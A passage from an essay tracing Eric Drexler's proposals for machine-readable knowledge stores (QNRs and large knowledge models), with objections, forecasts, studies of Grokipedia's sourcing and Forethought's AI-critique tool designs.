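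Drexler's approximate unification would do something like this with embeddings. Two entries match if their embeddings are close enough, and a blank becomes a value that the system can narrow down gradually. The table below illustrates this with an invented drug.

| | Finding 1 | Finding 2 | Merged record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | drug A | drug A | drug A |
| Condition | high blood pressure | hypertension | one condition, because the embeddings nearly coincide |
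| Patients | adults under 65 | adults, ages not given | adults under 65 |
| Fall in pressure | 8 to 12 points | 10 to 15 points | 10 to 12 points |
| Kidney damage | none | some | conflict: keep both results |

Embeddings help match the entries for the condition, where the two findings use different words for the same thing. Unification is riskier for the patients entry, because it fills the gap in Finding 2 with "under 65" when that trial may have enrolled mostly older people. If it did, the kidney results may not conflict, since the drug could be safe for younger patients and harmful to older ones, but the merged record would no longer show that difference in age. For the fall in pressure, unification takes the overlap of the two estimates, whereas a statistician would pool them.

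Much also depends on how close two items must be to count as a match. A loose threshold might merge "hypertension" with "hypotension" (low blood pressure), because the two words appear in similar contexts. Comparison alone cannot settle which kidney result is right. A person or program must go back to the trials, which is possible only if the store has recorded each result's source.

### The link to hypertext publishing

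Drexler mentioned neither hypertext nor his 1991 paper in the prospectus or the forum post, so treating the two proposals as one continuing project is an interpretation, though a reasonable one. In *QNRs* he wanted bodies of machine-readable knowledge "with characteristics of both literatures and associative memory", and in both proposals he wanted a shared literature that people can revise and in which related claims are easy to find and compare. People would make the links between claims in the hypertext proposal, while machines would find most of the connections in the later one.

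Comparing claims by their embeddings would address a weakness of Xanadu, which tracked characters and so lost the criticism of a claim when an author reworded it. A reworded claim should have nearly the same embedding as the original, so a search from either version can find the same objections. Machines could also check claims that no human critic has the time or motivation to examine. But they would be comparing claims only with other claims, so they would miss a mistake that nobody had contradicted, and a mistake copied across many documents might even look well supported.

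Peter McCluskey, an investor and blogger, reviewed the report in *QNR Prospects* (2022). The reviewer is very probably the same Peter McCluskey who wrote CritMail, since both have long-standing ties to the futurist circle around the Foresight Institute. The review does not mention hypertext either, but it notes an overlap with Arbital, a failed website for collaborative explanation and debate. In the discussion below the review, McCluskey suggested that a system might estimate how reliable each claim in a book is from the reputations of the works cited for it. This comes closer to testing ideas than similarity search does, but like Drexler's filters, it could shut out unknown critics.

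McCluskey also considered who would control the store, and thought the most obvious outcome was that Google would build one privately, for purposes such as placing advertisements. Wikipedia could take a more open approach by adding a QNR to each of its widely used pages. However, adding concepts piecemeal seemed likely to lower the quality, and a common system of embeddings would need more central management than Wikipedia usually has. McCluskey had only "weak hopes" that QNRs would favour decentralised projects. In 1986 Drexler had rejected central editors so that anyone could publish, and a store that depends on one organisation's encoder would be less open than that.

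### Objections

Several readers could not work out what a QNR is. One asked Drexler for a brief mathematical definition and did not see how he had defined a syntax over embeddings that generalises both logic and natural language. Another, commenting on McCluskey's review, had read parts of the report and still could not "crisply define" a unified core. McCluskey replied that Drexler's rules for combining QNRs are much more general than those of ordinary grammar, but had no clear answer to this kind of confusion.

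The graph is easy to define, but Drexler gave no rule for deciding which QNR correctly represents a given sentence, or when one QNR follows from another. Formal logic has such rules, but he left these matters to training. He also wrote that no sharp line separates QNRs from representations already in use, and saw this as an advantage because it made QNRs more realistic. The lack of a clear boundary also makes the proposal hard to test, since almost any system that combines graphs and embeddings could count as a partial success.

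Other objections concern whether people could understand the store. Drexler hoped that its separate parts would have separate meanings, so that people could inspect and correct an AI system's knowledge somewhat as they edit a list of statements. A correction would then reach every system that relies on the store, but so would a mistake. McCluskey agreed that this should be easier than searching a single giant network, where the difficulty of finding a particular belief probably grows in proportion to the knowledge stored. For one component of a QNR store, McCluskey guessed that the difficulty grows at worst with the logarithm of the number of concepts. If so, going from a million concepts to a billion would make the task at most 1.5 times as hard, rather than a thousand times.

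A commenter on Drexler's post doubted that the gain would be real, citing what they called "conservation of computation". Suppose a network does something impressive using internal representations too complicated for people to follow. Its designers then force it to keep its knowledge in simple, readable graphs, and it performs just as well. The commenter thought the complicated material would most likely have moved into whatever parts of the system the designers left unconstrained, and that a more powerful learning algorithm would be better at moving it there. The commenter still thought QNRs useful for getting a rough picture of what an AI system knows.

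Drexler replied that he did not understand the phrase, but agreed that it matters where a system stores its knowledge and does its computing. He rejected the assumption of a single agent with a single learning process. He imagined many specialised systems, each with enough resources for its own task and not vastly more, drawing on a large shared store of knowledge. A system that drives a car, for example, does not need to know quantum physics. Opaque networks would still supply skills such as fluent conversation.

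This fairly answers the worry that one powerful agent will hide what it knows, but it does not deal with opaque content inside the store. An embedding can hold information that no label describes, and programs trained together to write and read the store may come to use this capacity in ways people cannot see. Drexler conceded in the post that, at worst, people might be able to tell what a QNR is about without understanding its content. A critic might then know that a passage concerns kidney damage but be unable to criticise its claims. Work in 2026 on translating a language model's internal states into English ran into a milder version of this problem, because the translations usually got the theme right but sometimes invented details.

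Another commenter pointed out that meanings drift, both in languages and in the brains of mice, and that Drexler had not discussed this in the post or the prospectus. In 2006, for example, astronomers adopted a definition of "planet" that excludes Pluto. An older text that counts nine planets was correct under the earlier usage, but a program that compares it with a newer text may report a factual conflict. If engineers retrain the encoder, new embeddings may also no longer be comparable with old ones. The engineers would then have to translate the whole store again or keep using the outdated encoder. Keeping the original texts would make a new translation possible, but it would mean maintaining two libraries.

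### What became of the forecasts

In early 2022 Drexler thought it would be "beyond challenging" to train a stand-alone model with reliable professional knowledge of everything from number theory to the Tang dynasty. Models have since acquired much of that breadth, although they still make up facts. They also write programs and proofs, in ordinary language and code, that people keep and build on, which is roughly what Drexler meant by literacy. Text has also proved a better medium for training than he suggested. *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* (Nastase and colleagues, 2026) describes large language models as absorbing "essentially all of the structures" of natural language. This weakens the claim that machines needed a new medium to become literate, though it doesn't settle whether text is the best form in which to store knowledge.

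His forecast about outside stores did better. Language models now routinely look up material before they answer, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation, and they often find it by comparing embeddings, as he expected. But the material is mostly ordinary text. Drexler also predicted that AI systems would probably use QNRs themselves to store and share large bodies of knowledge, but no publicly known project has built such a store at scale. Researchers have trained small language models on graphs of logical meaning, and one commenter saw a similar approach in OpenCog Hyperon, an AI design that Ben Goertzel and colleagues described in 2023. When McCluskey later reaffirmed the review, McCluskey still wrote about what QNRs would do "if implemented".

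McCluskey suggested in 2022 that companies might be building such systems in secret, which outsiders cannot rule out. A simpler explanation is that every new model and every person can read a store of text, while a store of QNRs is useful only to systems that share its embeddings. Whoever built the first QNR store would have to pay to translate a literature into it before any other system could read it.

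## Large knowledge models, 2025

Drexler returned to that cost in 2025 and judged it "large but affordable". He reasoned that AI companies had already trained models on text at the scale of a civilisation, and that translating text into embeddings should cost roughly the same. The estimate is part of his proposal for large knowledge models (LKMs), stores of machine-synthesised knowledge that keep track of their sources. He published the proposal as *Large Knowledge Models* in his Substack newsletter, *AI Prospects*, on 4 March 2025 and updated it on 2 July. It did not come from Oxford, where the Future of Humanity Institute had closed on 16 April 2024 after the Faculty of Philosophy froze its hiring and fundraising and then declined to renew its remaining contracts.

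Drexler doubted that policy papers, conferences, news reports and tweets could help people understand advanced AI as fast as it was changing the world. In the 1980s he had worried that readers could not find criticism of the claims they read. Now he worried more that the parts of an answer were scattered across fields and nobody was putting them together. If people were missing solutions to "problems of existential magnitude" for that reason, he wrote, better integration of knowledge should perhaps be a "first-rank priority". He had also used "first-rank" when writing about hypertext publishing in the abstract of his 1991 paper.

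### What an LKM adds to retrieval

In ordinary retrieval-augmented generation, a program finds stored passages by similarity search and pastes their text into the language model's input, so that the model can use and cite them in its answer. Drexler thought this worked well enough to be useful, and praised OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web repeatedly and writes a report with sources. But each passage is cut off from its context, and the model has to interpret it again each time. Anything the model concludes from several passages usually reaches only one user.

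An LKM would keep those conclusions. It would store knowledge as bundles of embeddings in latent space, where neural networks represent meanings. A language model would read the bundles directly instead of reading text. After comparing or combining bundles, the system would save the result as a new bundle, with links to the documents and earlier bundles it came from. Engineers could add or remove a bundle without retraining the model.

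*LLMs and Beyond* (2025), a companion post from April, estimates how many distinct meanings latent space could hold. It uses cosine similarity, a score that is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Between random embeddings of *N* numbers, the score averages zero with a standard deviation of 1/√*N*. For the 4,096 numbers in Meta's Llama models, that is 1/64, or about 0.016. A score of 0.15 is more than nine standard deviations above the average, so random pairs almost never reach it. Drexler calculated that more than 100 billion billion embeddings could fit with every pair scoring below 0.15. Latent space therefore has enough room, but training places related meanings close together, so the calculation does not show that a network would keep two subtly different claims apart.

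Most of these benefits do not obviously depend on latent space. A store of plain text could also keep conclusions, cite their sources and accept corrections. Drexler prefers embeddings because, he argues, putting an idea into words loses some of its meaning, and repeated rewriting would lose more. That is plausible, but he reported no test comparing an LKM with a well-kept text store.

### One disputed claim

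In a hypothetical example, a town installs speed cameras, and its council reports that road injuries fell by 40 percent, from 50 a year to 30.

1. The system takes in the council's report, twelve news articles that repeat its figure, and a university study. It translates their claims into embeddings and records where each one came from.
2. It compares the claims. Thirteen of them nearly coincide, but the articles all name the council as their source, so they add no evidence to the report. The study found that injuries fell by 30 percent in similar towns without cameras. At that rate this town would have had 35 injuries anyway, and 30 is only about 14 percent below 35.
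3. The system keeps both estimates and records why they disagree: the council compared the town with its own past, while the study compared it with other towns. The store also holds a conclusion that the system drew earlier from the council's figure, that the cameras had paid for themselves.
4. The council finds five injuries that it had missed, which raises its count from 30 to 35. The system corrects the figure and follows the links to everything that depended on it. The estimated benefit drops from 14 percent to zero, and the system withdraws its conclusion about cost.
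5. A resident asks whether the cameras worked. A language model answers that injuries fell by 30 percent, but fell just as much in towns without cameras, and it links to the study and the council's correction.

The store could trace the cost conclusion in step 4 only because it had recorded how the system reached it. The comparison in step 2 worked only because the journalists named their source. If they had copied the figure without attribution, the system might have counted thirteen independent reports.

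### Modelling what people claim to know

Drexler expected the word "knowledge" to start arguments about truth. To avoid them, he suggested that an LKM could model "what people claim to be knowledge", along with each claim's origins, the evidence for it and the disputes about it. In his example, an LKM that impartially recorded both scientific measurements of the Earth's shape and flat-earth theories would contain far more detailed and consistent evidence for the measurements. Readers could see from that evidence which to believe, without the LKM having to label either as true or false.

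This approach works well for flat-earth theories because their supporters have produced little evidence. It helps less when a false claim has a large literature behind it, or when the evidence is thin on both sides. It is also not fully neutral, because Drexler wanted the system to filter out "semantic noise" and favour claims that fit with well-supported facts, and both require judging which facts are well supported.

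Drexler's own example of fragmented knowledge is atomically precise mass fabrication, the technology he has promoted since the 1980s. He wrote that few informed experts doubt it is physically possible, and added in a footnote that there are "remarkably few informed experts". Whether an LKM reported a consensus or a controversy would depend on whom its builders counted as informed.

Drexler expected competing LKMs, some of them private, and did not want a single model to settle such questions for everyone. He thought this variety would prevent "single points of epistemic failure". A reader who distrusted one model's treatment of a subject could consult another, provided the models differed in substance.

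### Who criticises and who filters

In an LKM, machines rather than human critics would do most of the searching for conflicting claims, and much of the filtering would happen before readers saw the content, under the builders' rules for merging and discarding. Readers could still choose between models. Drexler also expected people and machines to work together on policy questions, but he did not explain how an outside critic would attach an objection or appeal if it were removed.

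Machines could examine far more documents than human critics, so a lack of objections would be more informative than in hypertext, but filtering could undo some of this gain. By the earlier calculation, if 90 percent of flawed arguments carry a visible objection, a reader who finds no objection to an argument should be about 91 percent confident in it. If the system discards a third of those objections as noise, that confidence should fall to about 71 percent, but the reader can't tell that anything is missing. An LKM would therefore need to show what it had searched and what it had discarded.

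The language model that presents the answer adds another filter, and it may guess when the store lacks the information. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often models guess on factual questions that they cannot answer correctly. The rates vary widely, and some leading models guess on more than half of these questions. This variation suggests that developers can greatly reduce guessing without a new kind of store. An LKM might still help answer the questions that a model would otherwise decline to answer.

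### Agreement among models

Drexler wanted the system to look especially for consilience, in which independent lines of evidence lead to the same conclusion. He noted that language models from American, European and Chinese companies already give similar answers to most factual questions. He found this unsurprising because the models all learned from many sources about the same world, and he expected good LKMs to converge in the same way.

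Agreement among models is weaker evidence when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three models each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80 percent of the time, and a question starts at even odds. If their errors are independent and all three answer "yes", the chance that they are right is about 98.5 percent. If all three learned the answer from the same document, the chance is still 80 percent. Drexler's explanation is convincing for facts that many people have observed separately, such as the location of a capital city. For a claim that began in one report and spread by copying, agreement mostly shows that the models' training data included the copies.

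Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by the AI company xAI's Grok model, shows how easily the copying can go unnoticed. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, collected nearly all of the 885,279 articles Grokipedia launched with. Of these, 56 percent had a licence notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia, yet only about one in 100,000 of Grokipedia's citations pointed to Wikipedia or its sister sites. Some copied articles had no notice, including one about a power station in West Bengal that reproduced Wikipedia's grammatical error "Commissioned on 1996". A system that relied on citations would count the Wikipedia and Grokipedia articles as separate support for the date.

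Agreement can still be useful when people can check it. In *Epistemic Substitution*, Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2025) had two AI models sort encyclopedia citations into types such as academic work and journalism, and asked two people to sort a sample. Where the two models agreed and the two people also agreed, the models matched the people on 134 of 135 citations. Where the models disagreed, the people often did too, so agreement between models was a good sign that a citation was easy to classify. It is weak evidence about factual mistakes that two models have absorbed from the same text.

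### Reading a store that is not in words

Drexler argued that recorded sources and derivations would make an LKM's reasoning easier to follow than knowledge stored in a language model's parameters. That seems right for a claim taken directly from a document, because a critic can read the document. But a conclusion that the system drew from dozens of other conclusions has no single source document to check. People would have to rely on a translation from latent space into words, and Drexler's case for embeddings is that words lose part of what embeddings contain.

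Today's models often write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can inspect. Owen Cotton-Barratt asked in *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* how LKMs would affect this transparency, and to what extent Drexler was right about them. He has read Drexler on AI for more than a decade and strongly recommends his work. The effect on transparency would depend largely on whether builders also kept a text version of each conclusion. This would give up some of the efficiency of latent space, but critics would have a definite statement to dispute.

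By mid-2025 researchers had built some of the parts, and Drexler could cite methods for compressing text into embeddings that language models can read, "Large Concept Models" that work on whole sentences, and models that do some of their reasoning in latent space. None of these is a shared store that accumulates knowledge. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later retrospective on two years of the newsletter, he still described the move to explicit, updatable knowledge as something that emerging advances "promise".

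### What AI-written encyclopedias show

Grokipedia is a large working example of machine-synthesised knowledge, so its faults are relevant to LKMs, though it is not one itself because it consists of text and belongs to one company. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that 5.4 percent of its citations at launch went to sources that Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable, compared with 2.9 percent on Wikipedia. A measure based on Wikipedia's own rules favours Wikipedia, but separate ratings of websites also indicated that Grokipedia's sources were less reliable.

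In September 2026, Mehdizadeh and colleagues compared 1,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles with their Grokipedia counterparts. Grokipedia had 21.8 citations per 1,000 words and Wikipedia had 34.0. The share of citations going to academic sources was about 2.7 times as high on Wikipedia, while the share going to user-generated material, such as social media posts, was 4.9 times as high on Grokipedia. These figures do not show which encyclopedia is more accurate. Adair (2026) judged Grokipedia's accuracy harshly in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* but credited AI with being good at finding obscure details.

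Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, examined the biographies of 1,614 American politicians. Grokipedia's version read as if written by a more conservative author than Wikipedia's for nine in ten Republicans, but for only about half the Democrats. Grokipedia moved the most liberal politicians' biographies further left and the most conservative politicians' further right, rather than favouring one party. A reader would be unlikely to detect this pattern from any single article, however carefully sourced.

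Readers can suggest corrections to Grokipedia but cannot make them. Techdirt's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April. Basically No One Noticed* (2026) described an investigation by Lawfare, whose writers submitted an edit saying that SpaceX had sold shares to the public. Other users had suggested the same edit, and some of their requests had been "in review" since the day after the sale on 12 June. Monakhova's *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска*, published on a Russian business site, reported that updates had resumed by late September. For several months, then, readers could infer almost nothing from the absence of a correction on a page.

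Some evidence supports Drexler's hope that competing stores would help one another. Mehdizadeh and colleagues cite a study by Leung and Strumpf of 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies, which found that people edited a biography more after Grokipedia published its own version. The increase was larger where the two versions differed more. This suggests that a rival account can draw attention to a page, though more editing does not guarantee better articles.

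### The risk of better knowledge

Drexler conceded that better knowledge could speed up war and job displacement as well as medicine and production. He called its effects unpredictable, but would still "bet on better knowledge leading to better outcomes". He expected that if rival powers saw their options more clearly, they would find arrangements that benefit them both, such as shifting their forces towards defence.

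The bet is reasonable if ignorance is the main thing keeping rivals from cooperating. If they understand each other well but want incompatible things, an LKM might help each plan more effectively against the other. Engineers can also use a technical answer at once, while negotiators need several governments to accept the same analysis before they can conclude a treaty, and Drexler offered no way to give the negotiators a head start.

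### AI-written criticism

Other proposals keep the text that people already read and have AI attach the criticism, which is closer to Drexler's original plan. *Design Sketches* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes extending Community Notes to the whole internet. AI would write sourced notes and predict which ones a broad range of readers would find helpful, so that a note could appear before people had rated it. Forethought put the cost at roughly 1 to 10 cents for a tweet-length post, which is negligible when spread over 10,000 readers.

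Using a program to predict readers' approval would relieve the shortage of human raters that keeps most notes on X hidden. But the program may learn what readers are willing to accept, and a correct but unwelcome note may still fail. Checking the predictions against readers' actual reactions, as Forethought proposes, would not remove this problem.

A second tool would highlight misleading rhetoric and misused citations as a person reads. Checking an hour's reading, 30 pages of 20 sentences each, takes 3 million tokens (word fragments) at five language model calls per sentence and 1,000 tokens per call. Forethought estimated that this would cost at least a dollar, and possibly hundreds, so it suggested starting with important or widely read texts.

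Forethought's plan for "provenance tracing" comes closest to an LKM. AI would break documents into separate claims, trace each one back through its citations and score the reliability of every step. Public databases would let people endorse or object to individual links, giving critics a way to challenge claims, which Drexler's 2025 post does not specify. Forethought warned that mistakes could accumulate when models build on other models' output. If each step is 98 percent reliable and errors are independent, a ten-step chain has only about an 82 percent chance of being entirely correct. An LKM that reasons from its own earlier conclusions would face the same problem.

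Forethought saw no obvious technical barrier to building these tools but worried more about getting people to use them, since most "won't care enough to proactively seek them out". CritLink had met the same problem by 2000. One remedy is to build the criticism into websites and browsers that people already use, but the companies that run them would have to agree and may not want to. The other is to serve experts first and let everyone else benefit indirectly, as weather satellites improve forecasts for people who never look at the data. Drexler had counted on a similar approach for hypertext in 1986.
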